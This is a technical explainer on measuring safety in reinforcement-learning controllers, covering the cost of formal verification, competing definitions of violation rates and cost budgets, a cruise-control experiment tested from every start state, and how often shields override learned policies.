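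The speed in the table was also measured on a different version of the controller from the one the safety theorem describes. The theorem assumes that the solver solves its optimisation problem exactly. Lu and colleagues note that a deployed controller can meet this condition by running the solver until it converges, but this may take more than ten iterations, and the number may again vary from state to state.

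### What a proof costs before deployment

Training the small and large controllers took Lu and colleagues 1.2 and 2.7 hours on one graphics card. They demonstrated the proof on a simpler system with two state variables. To prove that the controller always keeps the state within its limits, they had to show that a certain expression is never negative. A numerical search for its minimum took 0.4 seconds and found 0.0828, but a search can miss the true minimum. Proving that the minimum is at least 0.0803 took 216 seconds, 540 times as long. They also estimated the largest set of start states from which it is possible to stay within the limits, and the proof covers a set with 92% of that area.

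Proofs take longer for larger systems. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) considered systems with linear dynamics and bounded noise, and verified a shield made of simple linear controllers instead of analysing the neural network. Averaged over ten runs, finding and verifying a shield took 0.82 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and 1.24 seconds for CartPole, both with a horizon of 500 steps. They built larger tasks by stacking copies of a helicopter model, with a horizon of 1,000 steps. Eight copies (224 state variables) took 70 seconds, 32 copies (896 variables) took 2,963 seconds, and 64 copies exceeded the one-hour limit. The standard deviation for 32 copies was 2,907 seconds, almost as large as the mean, so the time for one run is a poor predictor of the time for another.

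Controllers that work from camera images take far more computing time to verify. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analyses a car that has to brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. It replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images, because no one can list every image a real camera might produce. It divides the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and computes which cells the car could reach from each one. Rounding every result outwards to whole cells makes the reachable set too large. Joining two or three control steps into one calculation reduces how often results are rounded but makes each calculation harder.

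For a controller that acts ten times per second, the analysis took about 125 GPU-hours with one step at a time, 169 with two and 374 with three. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) The number of cells proved safe rose from 390 to 2,892 and then to 5,739. Total GPU time tripled, but the time per safe cell fell from about 19 minutes to about 4. Simulations had already found crashes from 3,521 cells, so the three-step analysis left 740 undecided. A report of verification time therefore needs to include coverage, because the fastest analysis here proved only 390 cells safe.

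A controller with a transformer, a larger type of network, took between 2,631 and 3,609 GPU-hours for almost the same numbers of safe cells. Cai and colleagues added up these times across machines with different processors and report them only for reference. They warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing a third variable into 100 intervals would give a million cells, which would take one processor more than four years at the three-step analysis's average time per cell.

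### Verification times on common hardware

In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, four programs attempted 12 tasks in which a neural network controls a physical system. Every program ran on the same server, so differences in hardware don't explain differences in runtime. The times below come from three of the programs.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
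| Quadrotor drone | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided, 9.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided, 5.6 s | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |

The shortest times for the drone and the double pendulum belong to programs that reached no answer. Like the crash at step 10, these runs look fast because they stopped early. No program was fastest on every problem. CORA needed about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time for the drone but three times as long for the navigation controller with standard training.

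The two navigation rows show that how a network is trained affects how long a proof takes. Both controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle, using networks of the same size. Robust training, which adjusts the network using whole sets of possible states instead of single ones, cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3.

Runtimes measured on the same hardware can still be for different problems. CORA was the only program to complete a proof for CartPole, in 227 seconds, but only after the range of each of the four start values was reduced to 40% of its original width. Since $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, the proof covers less than 3% of the original set of start states by volume. The fourth program, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, it found a violation in 0.03 seconds, while the other three programs proved that the controller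 met the specification under the original timing.

Runtime also depends on how the program is written. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026, on the same hardware, after its developers rewrote some of its libraries. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the efficiency of each program's language also affects runtime. The controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons, so we can't tell from these figures how long a proof for a large network would take.

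### Spreading the offline cost over episodes

Offline time and runtime can go into one total if the controller's expected use is known. Let $C_{\text{off}}$ be the offline cost, $D$ the number of episodes that the controller will run after deployment, and $\bar R$ the mean computing time per deployed episode. The total cost per episode is then

$$\bar R + \frac{C_{\text{off}}}{D}.$$

The 374 GPU-hours for the braking system are about 1.35 million seconds. That averages about 22 minutes per episode over 1,000 episodes, 1.35 seconds over a million, and 1.35 milliseconds over a billion.

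The same calculation can compare a shield with a proof done in advance. The CartPole proofs by König and colleagues took a median of 180 seconds, while the shield in the example above uses 6 ms of computing per episode. If the two controllers were otherwise alike and the shield took no computing time to build, the proof would use less total computing time after 180 / 0.006 = 30,000 episodes.

Failed attempts and retraining tend to make the real offline time longer than a paper's headline time. For 16 stacked helicopters, Xiong and Jagannathan needed 164 seconds on average to generate and check one family of controllers, but 458 seconds to arrive at a shield they could verify. Retraining adds time because a proof about the learned controller applies only to the version that the verifier analysed. If developers retrain the controller every 10,000 episodes and verify it again each time, $D$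 is 10,000 for each proof, however long the product stays in use. If a shield doesn't depend on the policy's internals, its proof can remain valid after retraining, as long as the model of the environment stays the same.

The formula also gives every second of computing the same weight. An hour on a server before deployment may matter very little, while a few extra milliseconds on a vehicle's processor can cause it to miss a deadline. Spreading the computing time over more episodes does not give the vehicle more time for a decision.

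## What counts as a failure?

So far, a failure has meant an episode that enters an unsafe state at least once. Many papers instead report a "violation rate", whose meaning varies. If a vehicle brushes against an obstacle for three steps and then drives on to its goal, one paper might count one failure, another three, and another none because the contact was too short to exceed an allowance.

### Several violation rates from the same episodes

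Most definitions start from a cost. The environment charges a cost $c_t$ at each step, which is zero if the state is safe and positive if it is unsafe. The cost of episode $i$ is the sum

$$C_i = \sum_{t} c_t^{(i)}.$$

A controller might run for 100 episodes of 200 steps each, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. In 80 episodes, it never enters an unsafe state. It spends 4 steps in unsafe states in each of another 15 episodes, and 60 steps in each of the remaining 5.

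| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one unsafe step | 20% |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 5% |
| Unsafe steps, as a share of all steps | 1.8% |
| Mean cost per episode, against a limit of 25 | 3.6, so the controller passes |

Two papers from 2026 use the term "violation rate" for the first two rows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, count an episode if any step in it incurs a safety penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, count an episode only if its total cost exceeds a threshold $d$, which they set at 25. The two rates are

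$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i > 0] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i > d].$$

The papers also count different episodes. Wang and colleagues count episodes from tests of trained controllers, 100 by default. Zhang and colleagues count training episodes, during which the controller is still changing. A failure rate of 20% in both papers would therefore not show that the two controllers were equally safe.

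The penalty can also start before anything goes wrong. In one task that Wang and colleagues use, a simulated running robot has walls in its way, and the environment penalizes it whenever it is within 9 units of a wall. An episode can therefore count as a violation even if the robot never touches a wall. In their tasks with small moving vehicles, the penalty for an obstacle applies only when a vehicle overlaps it.

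### Failures per episode and per step

A failure rate also depends on exposure, meaning how much driving or balancing the controller did while it could have failed. If $F$ is the number of failures, the rate per 1,000 steps is

$$1000 \times \frac{F}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}.$$

Five failures in 100 episodes is a rate of 5% per episode, however long the episodes are. If they average 50 steps, the controller ran for 5,000 steps and had 1 failure per 1,000 steps. If they average 200 steps, it ran for 20,000 steps and had 0.25 failures per 1,000 steps.

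The more useful rate depends on the job. A delivery operator wants to know the risk per trip, and a rate per step would make slow trips look safer only because they have more steps. For a machine that runs all day without a natural end point, episodes are only a way to divide up the simulation, so a rate per hour makes more sense.

Waiting can lower a controller's failure rate per step without making its driving safer. Suppose the vehicle with 50-step episodes stands still for 150 steps before each trip and then drives exactly as before. It still fails in 5% of its episodes, but its rate per 1,000 steps falls from 1 to 0.25. Timeouts have the same effect, because a stuck vehicle adds safe steps to the denominator until the episode ends. This matters for comparisons with verified controllers, which may stop or slow down more often.

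The time between failures also depends on the length of a step. With the two CartPole step lengths mentioned earlier, one failure per 1,000 steps is one every 20 seconds if steps last 0.02 seconds, or one every 100 seconds if they last 0.1 seconds.

Counts of unsafe steps also depend on the length of a step, since the same contact lasts for more steps if they are shorter. The simulated running robot normally makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, so one second too close to a wall is 20 unsafe steps. At intervals of 0.01 seconds it would be 100, and only this second count would exceed a threshold of 25 unsafe steps. Wang and colleagues let the interval vary, but they count each episode at most once, which avoids most of this problem. With very long steps, a brief contact could still begin and end between two checks and go uncounted.

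### What a cost budget permits

The threshold of 25 comes from a common way of setting up safe reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for the controller with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] \le d.$$

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup for a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Some of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. In *CRAX*, a controller counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

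With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a controller could spend 24 steps in unsafe states in every episode and still be "safe" by this rule, although its failure rate would be 100% if any violation counted as a failure. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would be unsafe 2.4% of the time. In one task from the benchmark, a robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards. A controller trained with an algorithm that respects the budget avoided most of the hazards, but not all, and reached 31 goals in an episode. One trained without any safety constraint went straight through the hazards and reached 33.

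Because the budget applies to an average, single episodes can go far beyond it. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

A mean cost of 25 guarantees only that at most a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100 or more. Exactly a quarter can reach 100 if the rest have a cost of zero. The mean does not usefully limit how many episodes exceed 25. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, trained controllers for a simulated swimming robot had a mean cost of 21.34, which was within the budget, but exceeded the threshold in 37.85% of episodes. If only one of these figures were reported, it would determine whether the controllers appeared to comply or fail.

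Discounting can loosen the budget further. Many algorithms multiply a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode is unsafe. The plain sum of the costs is 100, but the discounted sum is only about 10. A controller that is unsafe for 100 steps could therefore meet a discounted limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues state their constraint in discounted form but report the plain sum, which is stricter.

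A budget of 25 also means different things in different tasks. Some costs in *CRAX* are all-or-nothing, such as the cost for exceeding a speed limit. Others grow with the size of the violation, so a walking robot's cost increases the further its foot lands inside a hazard, and the cost for a robot that has to crouch under a low ceiling increases the higher it rises. In Wang and colleagues' small-vehicle tasks, each step of overlap with an obstacle adds a cost of 10, so the third such step would exceed a budget of 25.

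There are still good reasons to use a budget. If the cost measures wear on a joint or a brief drop in comfort, banning it entirely could rule out every useful controller. Tomilin and colleagues also point out that users can make a task harder or easier by tightening or relaxing the limit. With a budget of zero, the average meets the limit only if violations have probability zero, so the constraint is close to the kind of property that a safety proof covers.

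But the budget complicates comparisons between a verified controller and one trained to stay under a budget of 25. The second controller has learned to commit violations within that budget wherever they earn more reward. Counting every episode with a violation as a failure therefore judges it by a rule it wasn't trained to follow. The count is still correct, and it may be what a user needs to know, but it doesn't show how safe the same algorithm would have been with a budget close to zero.

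Budgets suit violations that a robot can survive. If a collision ends the episode, it produces only one unsafe step, with a cost of 1, so the episode stays well under the budget of 25. A vehicle could therefore crash on every trip without exceeding the budget. The designer of such a task has to assign crashes a higher cost or count them separately.

### Measuring how bad the violations were

Neither a failure count nor a violation rate shows severity. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a "violation magnitude", which they define as the average amount by which cost exceeds the threshold, taken over the episodes that exceed it:

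$$\frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{i:\,C_i>d}(C_i-d),$$

where $N_V$ is the number of those episodes.

Their published figures do not fit this definition, however. In one task a simulated car drives around a circular track. With TD3 and a basic penalty on cost, 53.00% of training episodes exceeded 25, with a magnitude of 17.18. If the magnitude were an average over only those episodes, the mean cost of all episodes could be at most

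$$0.53 \times (25 + 17.18) + 0.47 \times 25 = 34.1.$$

The mean cost in the paper is 38.06. The numbers fit if the published average excess covers all episodes, with compliant ones counted as zero. The average excess in a violating episode would then be about 32, nearly twice the published figure. An average over all episodes also falls when violations become rarer, even if each one is as bad as before, so it doesn't measure severity on its own.

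Rate and magnitude can rank two methods differently under either reading. For a four-legged robot on the circular track, training with the basic cost penalty exceeded the threshold in 31.26% of episodes, with a magnitude of 1.76. A more elaborate way of adjusting the penalty lowered the rate to 21.32% but raised the magnitude to 3.61. The second method's results varied a lot across five training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. For the swimming robot, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose also lowered the violation rate, from 35.43% to 11.30%, but raised the magnitude from 1.78 to 2.44.

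Even a correctly measured excess cost may have little to do with harm. If every unsafe step costs 1, the excess measures how long a robot stayed in unsafe states. A robot that stops just inside a hazard zone for 60 steps then scores worse than one that hits a wall at full speed but touches it for only one step. Graded costs help if they rise with something harmful, such as the speed of impact or the depth of an overlap, but ten light touches can still add up to the same total cost as one heavy collision.

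### Violations during training

Most comparisons count failures after training, when the controller no longer changes. They leave out crashes during training, which only use computing time in a simulator but are physical crashes when a robot learns in the real world. A verified controller that was unprotected during training has no advantage in this phase.

Even a low rate of unsafe steps adds up over a long training run. Tomilin and colleagues train each controller for 500 million steps, so if one step in 1,000 were unsafe, the controller would take 500,000 unsafe steps before anyone tested the finished version. They report the safety of the final controllers separately from how much each method violated the constraint while learning, because a method can satisfy the constraint by the end of training after violating it for much of the run.

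Failure rates during training can be very high even for methods designed to limit safety violations. On a task where a simulated car must press the right button and avoid obstacles, Zhang and colleagues found that the basic penalty method exceeded the threshold in 89.77% of training episodes and their own method in 50.16%. These figures are averages over training, so the finished controllers could do better or worse.

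Part of the reason is that the penalty reacts late. The basic method puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and adjusts it after every update of the controller:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{mean cost} - d)\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.035$, the setting that Zhang and colleagues use, and a mean cost of 45 against a budget of 25, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.7 per update. If training favours safe behaviour only once the multiplier reaches 3.5, the controller exceeds the budget for five updates before it starts to change. The multiplier then stays high until the cost drops below 25, so the controller may become too cautious. After that, the multiplier falls and the cycle starts again.

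*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is designed to shorten this delay by adding an extra penalty that applies only while the cost is over budget. The penalty is weaker when a small change in the controller's parameters has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting, and stronger when the cost barely responds.

The paper introduces three measures to evaluate the method. Time-to-safety is how quickly the controller gets back within the budget, reward preservation is how much reward it keeps while doing so, and violation frequency is how often it breaks the constraint over all of training. "Recovery" here means getting back within the budget over many training updates, not a vehicle steering back onto the road within an episode.

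Recovery time measures how long a violation lasts, which a violation rate does not. Suppose two training runs are each over budget for 100 of 1,000 updates, one for a single stretch of 100 updates and the other for 50 separate stretches of two. Their violation rates are the same, but the first takes 50 times as long to recover. A short recovery time is not always reassuring, since the second run keeps going back over budget. Reward preservation is useful alongside recovery time because a controller could restore safety at once by standing still.

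### An experiment that tested every start state

A failure count misses controllers that stand still or fall behind. For example, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer trained a simulated car to follow another car without hitting it. This task is called adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

The state consists of the gap $p$ between the two cars and the rate $v$ at which the gap is growing, so $v$ is negative when the follower is catching up. The follower can open the gap with acceleration $A$, close it with acceleration $B$, or, if the two speeds already match, keep the gap as it is. A state is safe if $p \ge 0$. To be sure of staying safe, the follower also needs enough room to brake, so $p$ must be at least $v^2/(2A)$ whenever it is catching up. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with $A$ at 5 metres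 per second squared, it needs a gap of at least 10 metres.

Opening the gap is always permitted. Before the follower may close it, the controller has to check that there will still be room to brake after a full control interval of length $T$:

$$p + vT - \tfrac{1}{2}BT^2 \ \ge\ \frac{(v - BT)^2}{2A}.$$

The left side is the gap at the end of the interval, and the right side is the distance needed to brake from the new closing speed. If the gap is 20 metres, the speeds match, and $T = 1$ second, $B = 2$ and $A = 4$, then the left side is 19 and the right side is 0.5, so the follower may speed up. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed that these rules prevent a collision over any number of control intervals, as long as the cars move as modelled.

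The proof covers a set of permitted actions but doesn't specify which of them the car should choose. Fulton and Platzer let Q-learning choose, which makes their system a pre-shield. A second check compares the car's actual movement with the model. If they differ, the proof no longer applies, so the shield lifts its restriction and the learner may try any action.

After training, the controller was tested from every start state on a grid, except those from which even full braking would end in a crash, which left 12,848 start states. Each test recorded whether the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the lead car, or followed it steadily. The experiment was then repeated with errors that reduced the gap by 2 units with a probability of 5%.

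| Training steps | Errors | Verified: crashed | Verified: fell behind | Verified: steady | Ordinary: crashed | Ordinary: fell behind | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | No | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | No | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
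| 10,000 | Yes | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The verified learner has a much lower failure count than ordinary Q-learning. Without errors, it never crashed, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from about 83% of the start states after 1,000 training steps. But the verified learner lost the lead car from about 98% of the start states, and a hundred times as much training reduced this only to 96%.

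In Fulton and Platzer's table, the verified learner fell behind from almost six times as many start states as ordinary Q-learning after 1,000 steps, but their text says it fell behind from significantly fewer. Their other claim, that it followed steadily more often, is correct (289 start states against 42).

Both learners faced the same start states. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,644 of them. The verified learner followed steadily from only 289 in total, so it must have fallen behind from at least 10,355, or 97%, of the starts where ordinary Q-learning crashed. Falling behind is safe but fails the task, and the proof permits it. Fulton and Platzer note that a controller could satisfy the safety rules by always increasing the gap.

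Ordinary Q-learning also fell behind the lead car nearly every time it avoided a crash, so the shield is not the only cause of falling behind. Ordinary Q-learning followed steadily from just 42 of the 2,204 starts where it didn't crash, or 1.9%, compared with 2.2% for the verified learner. Neither had learned the task well, and more training hardly changed the crash rate of ordinary Q-learning. A stronger unverified learner would have been a harder test for the shield. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary, and their table gives one count per setting, without showing how much results vary between training runs.

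If neither the controller nor the environment involves chance, testing every start state on the grid finds all the dangerous ones. However, the percentages, like the safe rate of Corsi and colleagues, give every situation equal weight, so they are not the probability of a crash on the road.

Excluding start states from which no controller could avoid a crash is another choice about what counts as a failure. This is a fair way to judge the controller, but someone who wants to know how often a car would crash needs to include those states or know how rare they are. The number excluded is unclear. Fulton and Platzer mention 20,000 possible start states when they discuss the runs with errors, but each row of the table adds up to 12,848. If 20,000 is the size of the full grid, more than 7,000 start states would have led to a crash under any controller.

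With errors, between three and seven start states led the verified learner to crash, all because of sudden changes to the gap, which the proof's model does not include. The runs involve chance, so repeating them from the same start states could give a slightly different count. In another test, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the learner for returning to situations that match the model. The number of start states that led to a crash fell from 3 to 2 at an error probability of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. The paper reports only crashes for this test, so readers can't tell whether the new reward made the car better at handling errors or made it hang back even further.

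### Counting safe arrivals

One way to catch a controller that is safe but useless is to count the episodes in which it does the job without a violation. This safe goal count is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s_t^{(i)} \notin U \ \text{for all } t \le T_i \,\big],$$

where $S$ is again the set of successful episodes. The rate of collision-free success in the household robot benchmark described earlier is the same idea, expressed as a share of all episodes. If a violation ends the episode, as it did for the hypothetical vehicles A and B, the safe goal count is simply the number of successes, 90 for A and 98 for B.

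In the cruise-control experiment, the "steady" column serves as the safe goal count. After 1,000 training steps, it is 289 out of 12,848 for the verified learner and 42 for the ordinary one. The verified learner still ranks first, but both counts are too low for either car to be used for cruise control. Someone who saw only the crash counts might have thought the problem was solved.

Merging safety with success loses information about failures. Like SPL, the safe goal count scores crashes and timeouts the same, so a controller with 60 safe arrivals and 40 crashes ties with one that has 60 safe arrivals and 40 timeouts. It also scores a vehicle that touches an obstacle once before arriving the same as one that crashes at the start.

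For the same reason, a higher safe goal count does not always mean fewer failures. By this count, a controller with 80 safe arrivals and 20 crashes ranks above one with 70 safe arrivals and 30 timeouts. That ranking may be right if a crash only dents a warehouse robot's bumper, but it would be absurd for a car with passengers. A crash penalty, like the one suggested earlier for the expected running time, could change the ranking. For example, a penalty of half a safe arrival per crash would give both controllers a score of 70.

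Tomilin and colleagues use a joint measure of reward and cost to compare algorithms across eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. In each of these 24 settings, the winner is the algorithm with the highest reward among those that stay within the cost budget. P3O, which increases its penalty step by step when costs are too high, won 8 settings but stayed within the budget in only 71% of the 24. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it in 96% but won only 2, because its rewards were low.

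The two columns together show a trade-off between winning and staying within the budget. P3O looks like the best algorithm by wins, but it broke the budget in 7 of the 24 settings. Wins also count only first places, so an algorithm that stayed within the budget and came a close second every time would have no wins.

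## Does the safety come from the learned policy or from the shield?

The counts so far describe whole systems, so when a learned policy runs behind a shield, the failure count covers both. A count of zero could come from a good policy that the shield rarely corrects, or from a bad one that it overrules at almost every step. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record how often the shield intervened and test the policy and the shield separately.

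### How a shield replaces an action

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, added shields to neural networks that had already learned to control fifteen simulated systems. Each shield has two parts. One is a fallback controller, a program simple enough to verify. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, one version of the fallback is a single formula,

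$$g(s) = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the pendulum's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. If the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, the formula gives a strong push to the left.

The other part is an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave while the fallback is in control. Zhu and colleagues describe this set with a polynomial $E$, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. A solver looks for coefficients that meet three conditions:

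$$E(s) > 0 \ \text{ for } s \in U, \qquad E(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for } s \in S_0, \qquad E(s') \le E(s) \ \text{ for every step } s \to s' \text{ under } g.$$

The first two conditions put every unsafe state outside the set and every start state inside it. The third prevents the fallback from increasing $E$, so the fallback cannot take the system out of the set.

At each step, the network proposes an action $\pi(s_t)$, and the shield uses the model $f$ to predict the next state. The action carried out is

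$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if } E\big(f(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big) \le 0, \\ g(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An intervention is a step on which the shield replaces the learned policy's action with the fallback's. The next state lies in the invariant whichever action is used, because the shield checks the learned policy's action before allowing it, and the fallback has been proved to keep the system in the invariant. If the model is right, a system that starts in the invariant therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

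This argument doesn't depend on any property of $\pi$. If we replaced the network with a program that picks actions at random, or one that always pushes right with full force, the proof would still hold and the failure count in simulation would still be zero. Zero failures in a shielded system are therefore evidence about the fallback, the invariant and the model, but not about the policy.

### Intervention rates

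Let $m_i$ be the number of interventions in episode $i$. The intervention rates per step and per episode are

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i > 0].$$

Suppose a shield intervenes 200 times in 100 episodes of 200 steps each, a rate of 1% per step. The share of episodes with at least one intervention is 100% if the shield intervenes twice in every episode, but 1% if all 200 interventions happen in one episode. Some papers instead give the mean number of interventions per episode, which is 2 in both cases.

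The rate per episode has a useful link to the policy's own failure rate. If a shield like this one never intervenes in an episode, every action in it was the policy's own, so the same episode without the shield would have gone the same way and been safe. An episode in which the policy alone would fail must therefore contain at least one intervention. With the same start states and the same random events,

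$$\text{failure rate of the policy alone} \ \le\ \text{intervention rate per episode}.$$

The rate per step gives no such limit, because a single bad action can be enough to cause a crash.

### Fifteen systems with and without a shield

Zhu and colleagues build a fallback by searching for a linear formula whose actions stay close to the network's, with a large penalty if the formula reaches unsafe states. If verification fails, the program shrinks the region of start states and tries again, then adds more formulas until they cover every start state. The fallback needed three formulas for the pendulum and four for CartPole.

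Each system was tested in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, with each step lasting 0.01 seconds. The "failures" in the table are those of the network without a shield, and the shield prevented all of them. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled into a steady state.

| System | Failures, network alone | Interventions | Interventions per step | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, fallback alone |
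|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 0.0013% | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The pendulum network needed the shield, even though the shield changed only about one action in 77,000. Without it, the network failed 60 times in 1,000 runs. If the runs with and without the shield began in the same states and each failure was in a separate run, the shield intervened in 60 to 65 runs, or about 6%. The failure counts have some random error, which the next section covers.

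The two columns of steps compare the shielded network with the fallback alone. On CartPole, the shielded network settles the system almost three times as fast as the fallback does. The paper doesn't give the number of steps for the unshielded network, so the figures don't show whether the shield slowed the network down.

In seven of the fifteen systems, including a satellite, a car suspension and the cooling of a data centre, the network had no failures and the shield never intervened. The network would have behaved the same way without the shield in those runs, so the step counts for the shielded network also apply to the network alone. In the data centre, for example, the network took 14.6 steps and the fallback took 40.1.

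The shielded network was faster than the fallback in all fifteen systems, though only slightly for a DC motor, where it took 11.9 steps and the fallback took 12.2. Zhu and colleagues list Oscillator among the systems where the fallback takes at least twice as long, but their figures give a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio is 2.8 for CartPole and 3.5 for a self-driving car.

In the seven systems where the shield never replaced an action, it still added between 2.03% and 8.71% to the running time, so all of this overhead came from checking. CartPole's shield replaced 1,799 actions and had a lower overhead than the shield for the car suspension, which replaced none.

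Zhu and colleagues attribute Oscillator's overhead of 21.31% to its large number of interventions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the shield intervened in fewer than 2% of steps, and each intervention only requires evaluating a linear formula. The check for whether to intervene probably adds more overhead, because the shield has to evaluate a polynomial of degree 4 at every step. With Oscillator's 18 state variables, this polynomial can have 7,315 terms, compared with 15 for the pendulum's two variables.

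These overhead percentages depend on what the original running time includes. Every run lasts exactly 5,000 steps, so none of the increase comes from extra steps.

### Why interventions can far exceed failures

The pendulum had about one intervention for each failure of the bare network. CartPole had 38, and Oscillator had 253.

Part of the difference arises because failures are counted as events and interventions as single steps. A policy heading for trouble may need correcting many times in a row. In a simulated platoon of eight cars, the network alone failed 40 times, and the shield intervened 1,080 times. After a correction, the network often proposed another unsafe action at the next step, and it took several corrections to bring the cars back to a state the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues found that all the states in which this shield intervened were unsafe.

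A shield also replaces some harmless actions. It rejects any action that leads out of the invariant, but the invariant contains only the states for which the solver found a proof. The network might have recovered by itself from some states outside it. For Oscillator, Zhu and colleagues concluded from the unsafe runs of the network alone that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The other 26%, about 24,000 interventions, were unnecessary. They attribute these to the search for a fallback, which penalized unsafe states heavily. Because this network made so many unsafe decisions, the search favored safety over staying close to the network's actions.

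The number of interventions therefore depends on the shield as well as on the policy. In the pendulum experiments, the shield never intervened when the limit was 90 degrees. With a limit of 30 degrees on the angle and a similar limit on the angular velocity, it intervened 414 times, and the network alone failed 41 times. With a limit of 23 degrees on the angle, interventions fell to 65 while failures rose to 60. Judging the last two policies by interventions would make the one with more failures look safer.

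### Fewer interventions at a higher computing cost

One way to avoid unnecessary interventions is to prove a larger invariant. A higher-degree polynomial can follow the boundary of the safe region more closely, so it usually permits more of the policy's actions, but it also has more terms to evaluate. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees on three systems, with a two-hour limit for finding an invariant.

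| System | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |

The missing combinations timed out. Degree 2 was too simple for the pendulum and the self-driving car, and degree 8 was too demanding for the platoon, which has 16 state variables.

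Raising the degree from 4 to 8 removed 24% of the pendulum's interventions and added about one percentage point of overhead. For the self-driving car, it removed only 4% and made the overhead almost four times as large. The number of terms probably explains the difference. The maximum rises from 15 to 45 for the pendulum, which has two variables, but from 70 to 495 for the car, which has four.

The intervention counts in this experiment are far higher than in the main one, where the pendulum had 65 and the self-driving car 236. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Comparisons within this table are still informative, but its counts should not be compared with those from the main experiment.

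### Networks in changed environments

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, then changed the environment and built a new shield for it without retraining the networks.

| Change | Failures, network alone | Interventions | Overhead | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 2.91% | 239 s |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 8.11% | 581 s |
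| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 6.53% | 483 s |
| Self-driving car, added obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 8.42% | 392 s |

The shields again prevented the failures. Each took less than ten minutes to build, while training one of these networks took at least 25 minutes, which is a practical advantage of keeping the shield separate from the network.

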